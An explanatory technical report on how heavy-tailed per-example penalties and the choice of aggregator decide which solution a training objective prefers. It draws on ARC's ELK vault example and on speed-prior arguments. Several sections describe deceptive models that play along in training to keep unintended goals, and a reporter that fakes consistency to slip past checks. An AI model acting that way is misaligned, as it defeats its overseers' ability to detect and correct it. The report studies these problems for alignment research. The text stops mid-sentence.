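# Heavy-tailed per-example penalties and outlier domination in training objectives

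## How training objectives add up penalties over examples

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to make one overall score as good as possible. That score, the objective, is nearly always an average over many examples, such as thousands of images or millions of passages of text. If a handful of terms in the average are enormous, they supply most of the total and the other examples have little effect on it. Statisticians call distributions that behave this way heavy-tailed. Training compares candidate models by their averages, so a few extreme terms can determine which candidate scores best.

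### The objective and how training lowers it

A common form of the objective is

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,p_i(\theta)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of all the model's parameters and $n$ is the number of examples. The loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ measures how wrong the model is on example $i$. If the model predicts 3 where the right answer is 5, the squared-error loss is 4. The penalty $p_i(\theta)$ measures something other than error, such as how long the model took to answer. The designer fixes $\lambda$, a positive number that sets how much one unit of penalty counts relative to one unit of loss. Practitioners call the added part a regularizer when it is meant to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and an auxiliary loss when it is a second goal trained alongside the first.

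Without the penalty, the training objective is the "empirical risk", the average loss over the training data. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, contrast it with the true risk, the expected loss over every input the model could receive. Nobody can compute the true risk because the distribution of those inputs is unknown, so the empirical risk serves as an estimate. The average penalty is also an estimate in this sense. A few extreme terms can make it a poor one, which is why statisticians have developed more robust estimates of the mean.

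Gradient descent is the usual way to make $J$ small. The gradient $\nabla J$ lists, for each parameter, how fast the objective rises as that parameter rises. Each step moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. Since $J$ is an average, its gradient is the average of the per-example gradients, and computing all of them at every step would be slow. Training therefore picks a small random batch $B$ of examples, a minibatch, and uses the average over that batch alone:

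$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla\big[\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,p_i(\theta)\big].$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose one input in 10,000 has an extreme penalty and each batch holds 100 inputs. About 99 batches in 100 will contain no extreme input. In the remaining one, that input's penalty may dominate those of the other 99.

### Penalties on parameters and penalties on inputs

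Some regularizers do not depend on the data. Ridge regression, a standard method for fitting a weighted sum of input features, adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the squared error, where $\|\theta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared parameters. The equivalent penalty on a neural network's weights is called weight decay. In the formula above, such a penalty has the same value $p_i$ for every example, so its average over $n$ examples is that same value. One huge weight can be an outlier among the parameters and dominate the sum of squares, but no input can be an outlier because the penalty is calculated without the inputs.

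Other regularizers take a separate value on each input, and these are the ones whose values can be heavy-tailed. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, describes several in a thought experiment about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the cameras will show. A second, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The designers want a reporter that translates what the predictor has worked out about the diamond, but they fear getting one that works out what a human watching the video would believe. Both reporters give the same answers to every training question and so have the same loss, which is why ARC looks for a penalty that distinguishes them.

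One candidate penalty is on complexity, with weight decay as a possible measure, and it depends only on the parameters. Another is on computation time, which varies between questions if the reporter can finish early on easy ones. The differences could be very large, since ARC points out that the world is full of exponentially difficult inference problems, such as recovering the text of an encrypted message. ARC considers it unclear whether a reporter would ever have to solve one to get a perfect training loss. A third candidate penalizes inconsistency across inputs. For example, a reporter might describe tampering in one situation but omit it in a nearly identical one where a human could not have noticed it. This penalty applies to a pair or group of inputs, but it is added up in the same way, with groups in place of single examples.

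### When several solutions fit equally well

In ARC's example both reporters have the same loss, and the one with the lower regularizer wins. Write $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ for the average penalties of two solutions A and B with equal loss. Then

$$J(A)-J(B)=\lambda\,(\bar p_A-\bar p_B),$$

and the sign of the right-hand side does not depend on how large $\lambda$ is. A designer who makes the penalty's weight tiny, hoping to keep its influence small, gets exactly the same winner. The weight matters only once the losses differ. If A's loss is higher by 0.01 and its average penalty lower by 0.5, A wins when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.02 and loses when it is smaller.

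Such ties are common. As Bandeira and colleagues explain, a linear regression with more parameters than data points has no unique best fit, and adding a ridge penalty with any positive weight $\lambda$ makes the solution unique. The smallest case has one data point and two parameters that must add up to 2. The pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (10, −8) all fit perfectly, with sums of squares of 4, 2 and 164. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the ridge solution approaches (1, 1), although the data do not favour it over the other perfect fits. Training data also fall far short of determining the parameters of a large neural network.

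Still, training may not find the solution with the lower objective. With a small learning rate, minibatch training settles near a local minimum, which may not be the lowest point overall, and the training method itself favors some solutions over others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models against learned measures of human preference, describes one such tendency, called "RL's Razor". Many different models may do well on a new task, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs, tends to reach those closest to the starting model, even without an explicit penalty for moving away. So the rule that the regularizer alone determines which solution is preferred holds exactly for objective values but only approximately for training runs.

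### KL divergence

To penalize a model for moving away from a fixed reference model, the designer needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For each outcome $x$, we take the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, then average these log-ratios, weighting each by the probability of $x$ under $P$. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

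Suppose a model can answer a question only with "yes" or "no". The reference model $Q$ outputs "no" with probability 0.001. After training, the new model $P$ outputs it with probability 0.1.

| Answer | Reference $Q$ | New model $P$ | Log-ratio | Contribution to the KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.999 | 0.9 | −0.104 | −0.094 |
| no | 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.605 | 0.461 |

The divergence is about 0.367, using natural logarithms. The answer that the new model gives a tenth of the time contributes slightly more than this total, and the rest of the sum is negative. Swapping the two models lowers the divergence to about 0.100, so KL is not a distance in the strict sense. The order also affects what the penalty discourages. With the new model first, the penalty is large for outputs that the new model produces often and the reference model hardly ever would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*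 calls this version the reverse KL and reports that most systems in its field used it as of 2026.

The objective in that field is to maximize the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. It fits the general form above, with the negative of the reward as the loss and $\beta$ in the place of $\lambda$. A language model has far too many possible outputs for anyone to sum over them all, so implementations let the model write a text and look at the log-ratios along it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the penalty for a single token, a word or piece of a word, as

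$$\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the model in training and the reference model. Here the per-example penalty is really a per-token one. It can be negative on a given token, as it is for "yes" in the table, even though the full divergence never is. It also has no upper limit. The logarithm does keep growth slow: a token to which the reference model gives one chance in a million adds at most 13.8 before the multiplication by $\beta$.

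### Heavy tails

In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Caltech computer scientist Adam Wierman uses a classroom to explain the difference between light and heavy tails. Fifty students report their heights, which add up to about 300 feet, and their numbers of Instagram followers, which add up to 1,025,000. Both totals are high. Height is light-tailed, so the total must come from many fairly tall students, because even a person of 8 feet 3 inches would supply under 3% of it. Follower counts are heavy-tailed, and the likeliest explanation for their total is one celebrity with about a million followers.

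The formal definition compares the tail, the probability of exceeding a large value $x$, with an exponential curve. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a random quantity $X$ heavy-tailed if, for every $\mu>0$,

$$\limsup_{x\to\infty}\frac{\Pr(X>x)}{e^{-\mu x}}=\infty.$$

A heavy-tailed distribution has a heavier tail than any exponential distribution. The Gaussian and the exponential are light-tailed. The standard heavy-tailed example is the Pareto distribution, for which $\Pr(X>x)=(x_m/x)^{\alpha}$ above a minimum value $x_m$. A Pareto with $x_m=1$ and $\alpha=2$ has mean 2. Its chance of exceeding 10 is 1%, compared with 0.7% for an exponential with the same mean, so they would be hard to tell apart in a small sample. The chance of exceeding 100 is one in 10,000 for the Pareto and about 2 in $10^{22}$ for the exponential. Among a million inputs, the Pareto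 would give roughly a hundred penalties above 100 and the exponential none.

Squaring or multiplying light-tailed quantities can produce heavy tails. If a model's error has an exponential tail, $\Pr(E>x)=e^{-x}$, then the squared error has the tail $\Pr(E^2>x)=e^{-\sqrt{x}}$, which is heavy. Wierman shows that the product of two independent exponential quantities, each with rate $\mu$, is also heavy-tailed. The product exceeds $x$ whenever both quantities exceed $\sqrt{x}$, so it exceeds $x$ with probability at least $e^{-2\mu\sqrt{x}}$.

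Definitions of "heavy-tailed" vary between research communities, as Nair and colleagues point out. The definition above is equivalent to saying that the exponential moment $\mathbb{E}[e^{sX}]$ is infinite for all $s>0$. *Economic Networks* (2022), a textbook that also uses exponential moments, notes that this includes the log-normal distribution, whose mean, variance and higher moments are all finite. Some writers reserve the term for power laws, whose tails shrink like $x^{-\alpha}$, which excludes the log-normal. *Sub-Weibull distributions* (2019) uses a graded scale, bounding the tail by a curve of the form $e^{-(x/K)^{1/\theta}}$, where $K$ sets the scale and $\theta$ is a tail parameter, unrelated to a model's parameters. $\theta=1/2$ gives Gaussian-like tails, $\theta=1$ gives exponential ones, and larger values allow heavier tails. Because the curve is only an upper bound, a large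 $\theta$ allows a heavy tail but doesn't prove that there is one.

Here "heavy-tailed" means having a tail heavier than every exponential, the broad sense of the term. Strictly speaking, no real dataset is heavy-tailed, because a finite set of numbers has a largest member. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) therefore call a bounded quantity "effectively" heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. This definition is sensible for penalties too.

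Two heavy-tailed distributions can differ widely in how much of a sum comes from their largest terms. In a Pareto distribution with $\alpha=2$, the largest 1% of terms make up 10% of the sum, while with $\alpha=1.2$ they make up 46%. Only the second comes close to what this report calls outlier domination, where a small share of the examples contributes most of the objective.

### Aggregators

An aggregator is a rule that turns many penalties into one number. If ten inputs have penalties 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 75, the mean (the sum divided by the count) is 10, at least twice as large as nine of the ten values. The median, the middle value when the penalties are sorted, is 3. Quantiles generalize the median. The 0.9 quantile is the smallest value that at least 90% of the penalties do not exceed, which is 5 here. The maximum is 75. If the largest penalty doubles to 150, the mean rises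 to 17.5 and the maximum to 150, but the median and the 0.9 quantile do not change.

An objective can aggregate penalties at two levels. For example, a KL penalty on generated text typically sums the log-ratios of the tokens within each text, then averages those sums over texts. A text's sum can therefore be extreme because of one very unlikely token or a long run of mildly unlikely ones.

Training uses the mean largely for convenience. The expected average over a random minibatch equals the average over the whole dataset, so steps on small batches take little compute and still go in the right direction on average. Medians and quantiles lack this property, and a batch of 32 inputs is nearly useless for finding the maximum over a million. Replacing the mean therefore makes training harder, and it can also change which of two solutions scores better.

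## How a few extreme penalties decide which solution wins

In the vault example from ARC's 2021 report, both reporters answer every training question identically, so only the regularizer determines which has the lower objective. ARC's arguments about the regularizer concern how much work each reporter does on a question. The average penalty also depends on how evenly that work is spread across questions, and ten questions with very large penalties out of 10,000 can be enough to change which reporter has the lower objective.

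### The direct translator and the human simulator

ARC calls the honest reporter the direct translator and the other one the human simulator. It supposes that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how they depend on each other. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then sets the human's variable to match. The simulator uses only the vault's planned actions and the video, including the part the predictor has forecast, to calculate what a person who saw them would believe. If a robber has tampered with the camera and taken the diamond, the translator answers that it is gone, but the simulator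 answers that it is safe.

The training questions all come from situations that people can judge correctly, where the two answers coincide and so get the same loss. ARC points out that if a person ever labels a case wrongly, the simulator copies the mistake and gets the lower loss. The regularizer then has to make up the difference. ARC's pseudocode gives the penalty a weight of $\lambda=0.1$, so an average penalty that is 0.5 lower makes up for a loss that is at most 0.05 higher.

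### Penalties on computation time and inconsistency

The speed penalty in the pseudocode is the time the reporter takes to answer one question. Training draws the questions at random, so over many steps it pushes down the average time. ARC adds that this works only if the reporter's parameters affect how long it spends on a given input, which they don't in a network that runs the same calculation every time.

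ARC is hopeful because the simulator must do inference in the human's entire Bayes net to answer even a simple question, while the translator may only have to look something up. The first difficulty is that the translator's work may grow with the size of the predictor's net, while the simulator's depends on the size of the human's. If the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables, the translator could have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question.

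The translator's one lasting advantage is that it can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. That would help if the simulator had to do more and more inference of its own to match the translator's answers. In ARC's counterexample, the training questions are too easy to require this, so the simulator's computation stays constant and a large enough predictor makes translation slower again. ARC doesn't rule out a cleverly designed dataset that would favor the translator, and considers this penalty more promising than the one on complexity.

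The inconsistency penalty detects odd patterns across many inputs. In ARC's example, the vault sometimes performs a harmless-looking action X, such as repeatedly accessing one memory location, that helps to corrupt the camera. Given X, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. A person who doesn't know what X does and sees a safe-looking diamond considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely. The simulator therefore reports tampering in 25% of cases, a safe diamond in 25%, and both in only 0.5%, whereas independent events with those frequencies would coincide in about 6% of cases. The translator's answers show no such negative correlation, so penalising it would put the simulator at a disadvantage.

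Training can find the correlation only if it tests the right combination of facts. The pseudocode picks a consistency check, runs the reporter on many inputs, and has a person score how implausible the resulting frequencies are. According to a comment in the code, picking checks at random gives an inefficient estimator, and importance sampling with adversarial tests (tests chosen to expose a fault) would be better. If most checks don't involve anything like X, a random sample may include none of the checks with a large penalty.

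ARC has a counterexample here too. A reporter could start from the simulator's answers, work out which correlations would reveal it, and adjust the answers to hide them. It would need to find where the human's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor on several inputs. But a model only twice the size of the human's net might reveal the same errors with a tiny fraction of the computation, and cheating could then be faster than translating. Such a reporter might even look more consistent than the translator, because it can overcorrect the correlations. ARC calls its general argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight".

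### A preference reversal in 10,000 inputs

As an illustration that is not in ARC's report, suppose the penalty is computation time and the human simulator takes 1 unit on each of 10,000 inputs. The direct translator takes 0.5 units on 9,990 of them, where it can look up the answer. On the other ten, it has to search through much of the predictor's net, taking 1,000 units each time.

| | Human simulator | Direct translator |
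|---|---|---|
| Penalty on 9,990 inputs | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty on the other ten | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 14,995 |
| Mean | 1 | 1.4995 |
| Median | 1 | 0.5 |

The simulator wins when the aggregator is the mean, but the translator wins when it is the median. The translator is twice as fast as the simulator on 99.9% of the inputs, but the other 0.1% account for two-thirds of its total penalty. A change in which of two solutions scores better is called a preference reversal when it comes from a few extreme terms or from a change of aggregator.

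Small changes to the size or number of the extreme penalties also reverse the preference. If each of the ten extreme inputs had a penalty of 500 instead of 1,000, the translator's mean would be 0.9995 and it would narrowly win. With penalties of 1,000, the translator also wins if there are only five extreme inputs, with a mean of 0.99975, but a sixth raises its mean to about 1.10 and it loses. One input in 10,000 therefore decides the winner, even though both reporters behave the same as before on all the others.

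Other aggregators also differ in which solution they favour. An average that excludes the largest 1% of penalties favours the translator, while an average over only the largest 5% favours the simulator. The median-of-means, which averages the penalties within blocks of inputs and takes the median of those averages, favours the translator whenever there are more than 20 blocks.

Using the median is not a way to select honest reporters, because the reverse case is just as easy to build. If we swap the table's two columns, the simulator is fast on most inputs and extremely slow on ten, so the mean favours the translator and the median favours the simulator. ARC's discussion makes this case plausible, since the simulator is the reporter that might run into exponentially hard inference problems on a few inputs.

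A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows how the reverse case could arise with a different penalty. It would penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. In a hypothetical series of ten attempted thefts, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, each time twice as fast as before. The screen is too quick for the camera to catch only in the tenth attempt. The simulator reports the diamond missing in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth, while the translator's answers hardly change. The simulator therefore gets a large penalty on only one of the nine pairs of successive attempts, which raises its mean penalty but doesn't affect the median.

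The proposal won one of the contest's prizes, but the organizers also described a counterexample to it. The predictor's internal state may not change smoothly with the world. For example, if it stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes its meaning. The translator's answers would then change abruptly too, possibly more than the simulator's.

### Sampling noise and importance sampling

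With large datasets, designers often compare solutions on a random sample. Suppose that someone draws 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs, with replacement, and compares the two reporters' means. The probability that the sample misses all ten extreme inputs is $0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$. (Without replacement it is 0.35.)

| Extreme inputs in the sample | Probability | Translator's sample mean | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
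| 0 | 37% | 0.50 | translator |
| 1 | 37% | 1.50 | simulator |
| 2 | 18% | 2.50 | simulator |
| 3 or more | 8% | 3.50 or more | simulator |

Two people who run the same comparison on different samples will therefore disagree nearly half the time. Larger samples help only slowly, and with 5,000 draws the translator still wins in about 12% of samples. The translator's penalty on a single draw has a standard deviation of about 32, while the two means differ by only 0.5, so it takes roughly 16,000 draws, more than the number of inputs, for the gap to reach twice the standard error.

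Importance sampling reduces this noise by drawing the influential inputs more often and giving each of them less weight. If input $i$ has probability $q_i$ of being drawn, the estimate from $m$ draws is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{p_{i_k}}{N\,q_{i_k}},$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs and $i_k$ is the input on draw $k$. Averaged over all possible draws, each $q_i$ cancels and the result is the ordinary mean penalty, whatever the sampling probabilities are, as long as none of them is zero where the penalty is not.

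Suppose that half of the draws come from the ten extreme inputs and half from the rest. Each extreme input then counts as 2 in the estimate instead of 1,000, and each ordinary one counts as 0.999. The mean is still 1.4995, but the standard deviation of a draw falls from 32 to 0.5. A hundred draws are now enough to show that the translator's mean is above 1.

Importance sampling makes the comparison more reliable, but it doesn't change what is being measured, so the preference reversal remains. A designer who hoped the translator would win is worse off, because 37% of the plain samples would have favoured it and almost none of the importance samples do.

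Without the division by $q_i$, the same draws would give the translator an average of about 500, because half of them come from inputs with a penalty of 1,000. An adversarial search for inconsistencies also shifts the objective from the average towards the worst cases, unless someone corrects for how the search found them. A designer might want this shift, but it should be a deliberate choice.

### Totals with one large term

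The illustration has only two sizes of penalty. For heavy-tailed penalties in general, probability theory gives a similar result, the principle of a single big jump. *The principle of a single big jump*, a paper on random walks, describes it as a folklore fact: a random walk with heavy-tailed steps reaches a very high point essentially because of one very large step. For a sum of $n$ independent penalties with the same distribution, the principle is

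$$\Pr(X_1+\cdots+X_n>x)\;\approx\;n\,\Pr(X_1>x)\qquad\text{for large }x.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that some single penalty exceeds $x$. The factor $n$ appears because any of the $n$ terms could be the large one, as *Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions in large deviations of sums* (2025) explains. The other terms keep their typical sizes. Strictly, the formula holds for "subexponential" distributions, which include the Pareto, the log-normal and nearly every heavy-tailed distribution used in practice.

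*The transition from homeostasis to stochasticity induced catastrophe* (2024) calls this the catastrophe principle and contrasts it with a "conspiracy" principle for light tails, under which many moderately large terms combine to make the total large, as with the students' heights in Wierman's classroom. When two Pareto penalties with $\alpha=2$ and a minimum of 1 add up to more than 100, one of them exceeds 100 on its own about 96% of the time. For exponential penalties with the same mean, the figure is 4%.

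If penalties are heavy-tailed and the average penalty on a batch is far above normal, the first thing to check is the largest term. This applies only to unusually large totals. Behaviour is more complicated in the range between everyday fluctuations, which follow a bell curve, and totals that come from one very large penalty. *Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions* is mainly about that range.

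How much of an ordinary total comes from its largest terms depends on how heavy the tail is. For the Pareto distribution there is an exact answer, which *Efficient Minimum Distance Estimation of Pareto Exponent from Top Income Shares* (2019) derives for incomes. The top fraction $p$ of the population consists of everyone above $x_m\,p^{-1/\alpha}$, where $x_m$ is the minimum. Adding up all values beyond that point and dividing by the total gives

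$$S(p)=p^{\,1-1/\alpha}\qquad(\alpha>1).$$

The formula applies only when $\alpha>1$, because the mean is infinite at $\alpha\le1$. For the top 1% of penalties, it gives the shares mentioned earlier, 10% of the total with $\alpha=2$ and 46% with $\alpha=1.2$. For the top 0.1%, the shares are 3.2% and 32%, respectively. Multiplying every penalty by a constant does not change these shares, because the formula does not include the minimum $x_m$. In the 10,000-input illustration, the top 0.1% held 67% of the total, which a Pareto distribution would match only with $\alpha$ near 1.06.

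*On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) shows that such a share tends to come out too low when measured on a sample from these distributions, and that with very heavy tails the bias remains significant even in very large samples. The paper uses the example of the 80/20 rule, under which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the wealth. If the same rule holds again within the richest fifth, and so on, the top 1% own about 53% of the wealth. The paper argues that the true share behind the original observation was probably closer to 70%.

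The same thing happens in the illustration, where the top 0.1% of a sample of 1,000 is a single input. That input's share of the translator's total averages 34% over all possible samples, about half of the true 67%. In more than a third of the samples, the share is only 0.1%, and those samples contain no evidence that extreme inputs exist.

### The influence function and the breakdown point

Statisticians have two standard ways to describe how sensitive an aggregator is to extreme values. The influence function measures the effect of adding a very small amount of data at one value $x$. For an aggregator $T$ and a distribution of penalties $F$, it is

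$$\mathrm{IF}(x;T,F)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0^{+}}\frac{T\big((1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon\,\delta_x\big)-T(F)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\delta_x$ is a distribution that always gives $x$. We mix a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $x$ into the data, see how much the aggregate changes, and divide by $\varepsilon$. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) notes that an aggregator whose influence function is bounded also has a bounded approximate bias when the data are slightly contaminated, and that statisticians call such aggregators B-robust.

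For the mean, the influence of $x$ is $x$ minus the mean, which has no upper limit. For example, the calculation behind the illustration starts with a translator whose penalty is 0.5 on each of 10,000 inputs, which puts its mean 0.5 below the simulator's. Raising the penalty on one input to 1,000 adds $999.5/10{,}000$, or about 0.1, to the translator's mean. Five such inputs nearly eliminate its lead, and a sixth puts the simulator ahead.

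For the median $m$ of a continuous distribution with density $f$, a penalty $x$ has influence $1/(2f(m))$ if it is above the median and $-1/(2f(m))$ if it is below. A penalty slightly above the median therefore has the same effect as a penalty of a billion. But this effect is large when $f(m)$ is small, so the median can be unstable when few penalties lie near it. For example, if 5,001 penalties equal 0.5 and 4,999 equal 5, raising two of them from 0.5 to 5 moves the median from 0.5 to 5.

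*The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) defines the breakdown point of an aggregate, such as a mean or median, as the smallest fraction of the values that can corrupt the result when they go to infinity. One value is enough to corrupt the mean, so its breakdown point for $n$ values is $1/n$, which shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Corrupting the median takes half of the values, or 5,000 in a dataset of 10,000.

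The remedian is more robust to extreme penalties than the mean, but less robust than the median. It takes medians of small blocks, then medians of those medians, so it needs to store far fewer values at a time than the median does, which would suit data that arrive in batches. With 101 blocks of 101 penalties, corrupting the result takes 51 bad values in each of 51 blocks, or about 25% of the data.

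These are worst-case measures, and the mean can be badly off and still rank two solutions correctly. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022), a paper for insurers, says that a single contaminated point makes the mean invalid, which is too strong when the mean is only used to choose between two solutions. In the illustration, reversing the ranking takes six inputs with a penalty of 1,000 each, though one input would be enough if its penalty were a million.

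Because the median has a high breakdown point, extreme penalties on almost half of the inputs can also leave it unchanged. If the translator's penalty were a million on 4,999 inputs and 0.5 on the rest, its median would still be 0.5 and it would still beat the simulator. Extreme values in an insurer's records may be errors, as the word "contamination" suggests, but an accurate measurement of a reporter's computation time is not. Whether that measurement should count depends on the purpose of the penalty.

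### Average and maximum computation in speed priors

Some AI safety researchers have considered speed penalties for a broader purpose than ARC's: making training less likely to produce deceptive models. Such a model has goals its designers did not intend, and it performs well in training so that training will not change them. This deception requires extra reasoning, which takes time, so a tendency to favour fast programs, usually called a speed prior, might count against it.

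In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger notes that there are many speed priors. Computation time can mean the maximum number of steps over all inputs or the average number on a particular distribution of inputs; ARC's penalty is an average. For circuits, it can mean the total number of components or only the depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations.

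A penalty on the maximum number of steps discourages different behaviour from a penalty on the average. Suppose the hardest input takes an honest model 100 steps and the easy ones take 10. A deceptive model that spends 5 more steps on every easy input has the same maximum as the honest model, so only a penalty on the average distinguishes them. If the deceptive model instead spends an extra 1,000 steps on one input in 10,000, its average rises by only 0.1 steps, but its maximum rises above 1,000, so a penalty on the maximum distinguishes them much better.

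*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues for speed priors by comparing three imaginary programs. An honest program directly pursues something close to the intended goal. A "simple deceptive" program stores only a very simple goal of its own, so in every episode it must work out again that it should cooperate for now and what the task requires. A "fast deceptive" program also stores the intended goal, and checks each time whether it is still in training. The fast deceptive program is slightly slower and slightly more complex than the honest one, so penalties on speed and complexity both favour the honest program. The simple deceptive program is simpler than the honest one but slower, so the result depends on how training trades simplicity against speed. The post argues that storing a useful fact usually adds a smaller total penalty than deriving it again each time,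 which favours the honest program.

The post defines speed by the number of steps on an average input, but its proposed training method limits the maximum. Designers would start with a low limit on thinking time and raise it in small increments until the model performs well. The honest program should, they hope, perform well before the limit is high enough for the slower deceptive one. The plan is weaker on easy inputs, because a limit just sufficient for the hardest task leaves spare time on the others.

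Hubinger is more sceptical and raises three objections. First, a strong enough speed prior favours a lookup table that has memorized every answer, so a usable version must also reward simplicity, and it is then hard to know whether honesty is worth its extra complexity. Second, a deceptive model with a memory could work out its strategy once and look it up afterwards, which nearly removes the time penalty. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* accepts this point and recommends against giving models a memory that lasts across episodes. Third, a model may search for programs to solve its task. The fastest search tends to find programs that are easy to specify rather than fast to run, so a speed prior on the outer model might produce a simple and possibly deceptive program inside it.

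Hubinger also gives a reason to prefer a limit on the maximum. In experiments on "double descent", neural networks just large enough to fit their training data generalize especially badly, and larger ones do better again. If total size is used to measure computation time, the fastest model that fits the data is one of those that generalize badly. Depth avoids this problem, since networks with very different ratios of depth to width perform about equally well. But depth corresponds to the maximum number of steps, so using it means giving up the average-based versions. Overall, Hubinger thinks that favouring speed probably increases safety but might make models less competitive.

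Both kinds of speed prior have counterparts in current language models. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* observes that a transformer, the standard design for such models, has a fixed number of layers, which sets a maximum on how many operations it can do in sequence before producing each token. A penalty on the length of a model's written reasoning acts through the reward instead, and training averages it over many tasks. The post itself suggests that speed might favour models that simply seek reward over models that first reason about why reward serves some distant goal, and that it might favour narrow habits suited to particular tasks over both.

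In *Scheming AIs*, philosopher Joe Carlsmith roughly estimates the time penalty for deception. If a model can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence on an input, and deciding to play along with training takes ten of them, the extra reasoning uses about 0.1% of the available computation. Carlsmith compares this with the benefit of storing a simpler goal, which might save 0.0001% of the parameters, and guesses that the time penalty matters more. But both effects are small enough for other influences, such as when the designers stop training, to outweigh them.

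When the penalty is averaged over inputs, heavy tails make it more likely that a few extreme values decide which model wins. Suppose an honest model has a penalty of 1 on each of 10,000 inputs and a deceptive model has a penalty of 1.001 on each. The deceptive model's total is higher by 10. But if the honest model's penalty on a single input is 12 instead of 1, and the deceptive model's penalties stay the same, the honest model's total rises by 11 and the deceptive model has the lower average.

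## Estimating the average reliably: Huber, Catoni and median-of-means

When designers have only a sample, which solution looks better can depend on whether the sample happens to include an extreme input, as with the two reporters. Statisticians have developed several estimators for this problem that, like the sample average, estimate the true mean, but are much less affected by a few extreme values.

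Suppose the penalties are $n$ independent draws from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The sample mean's mean squared error, which is its squared distance from $\mu$ averaged over all possible samples, is $\sigma^2/n$ for every such distribution, so heavy tails do not increase it if the variance stays the same. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, warn that this measure can mislead, because an average over all samples need not reflect the error in a typical one. They instead allow a small probability of failure $\delta$ and bound the error on the remaining samples. With $\delta=0.01$, the bound holds for 99% of samples.

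### Huber's loss and Catoni's estimator

The sample mean is the value $y$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i-y)=0.$$

Each penalty $X_i$ pulls $y$ towards itself in proportion to its distance, without limit. The statistician Peter Huber limited the pull by changing the function that $y$ minimizes. The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances, and Huber replaced the square with

$$\Psi_c(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/2 & |x|\le c\\ c|x|-c^2/2 & |x|>c.\end{cases}$$

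This Huber loss is a parabola near zero and a straight line further out. Its slope, which determines the pull, grows until the distance reaches $c$ and then stays at $c$. *Selected topics on robust statistical learning theory* (Lerasle, 2019) describes the resulting estimates as lying between the mean and the median. The ten penalties used earlier to compare aggregators, nine between 1 and 5 and the last 75, have a mean of 10 and a median of 3. Their Huber estimate is 3.11 with $c=3$, 3.89 with $c=10$, and equal to the mean once $c$ is at least 65. The estimates for $c=3$ and $c=10$ stay the same if the 75 becomes 75 million.

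Penalties often have a long tail on only one side, and when they do, the cap pulls the estimate below the true mean. Raising $c$ as the sample grows reduces this bias, and the higher cap is tolerable because a single large value shifts the average less when there is more data.

In 2012 the mathematician Olivier Catoni proposed a family of estimators that make this trade-off precisely. They solve

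$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\psi\big(a(X_i-y)\big)=0,$$

and one standard choice of $\psi$ is $\log(1+x+x^2/2)$ for positive $x$, with the mirror image $\psi(-x)=-\psi(x)$ for negative values. When $x$ is small, $\psi(x)$ is almost exactly $x$, so ordinary penalties count just as they do in the mean. When $x$ is large, $\psi$ grows only logarithmically: $\psi(10)$ is about 4.1 and $\psi(1{,}000)$ about 13.1. The pull has no upper limit, but a penalty a hundred times further away pulls only about three times as hard.

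The constant $a$ sets where the discounting begins. Catoni's value is close to $\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/(n\sigma^2)}$. With 10,000 penalties and 99.99% confidence, $a(X_i-y)$ reaches 1 only for a penalty 22 standard deviations from the estimate, and even there its pull on the estimate is 8% weaker than in the mean. As the sample grows, $a$ shrinks and the discounting starts further out, so the estimator approximates the mean rather than something closer to the median.

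Lugosi and Mendelson's survey gives the guarantee. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, Catoni's estimate $\hat\mu$ satisfies

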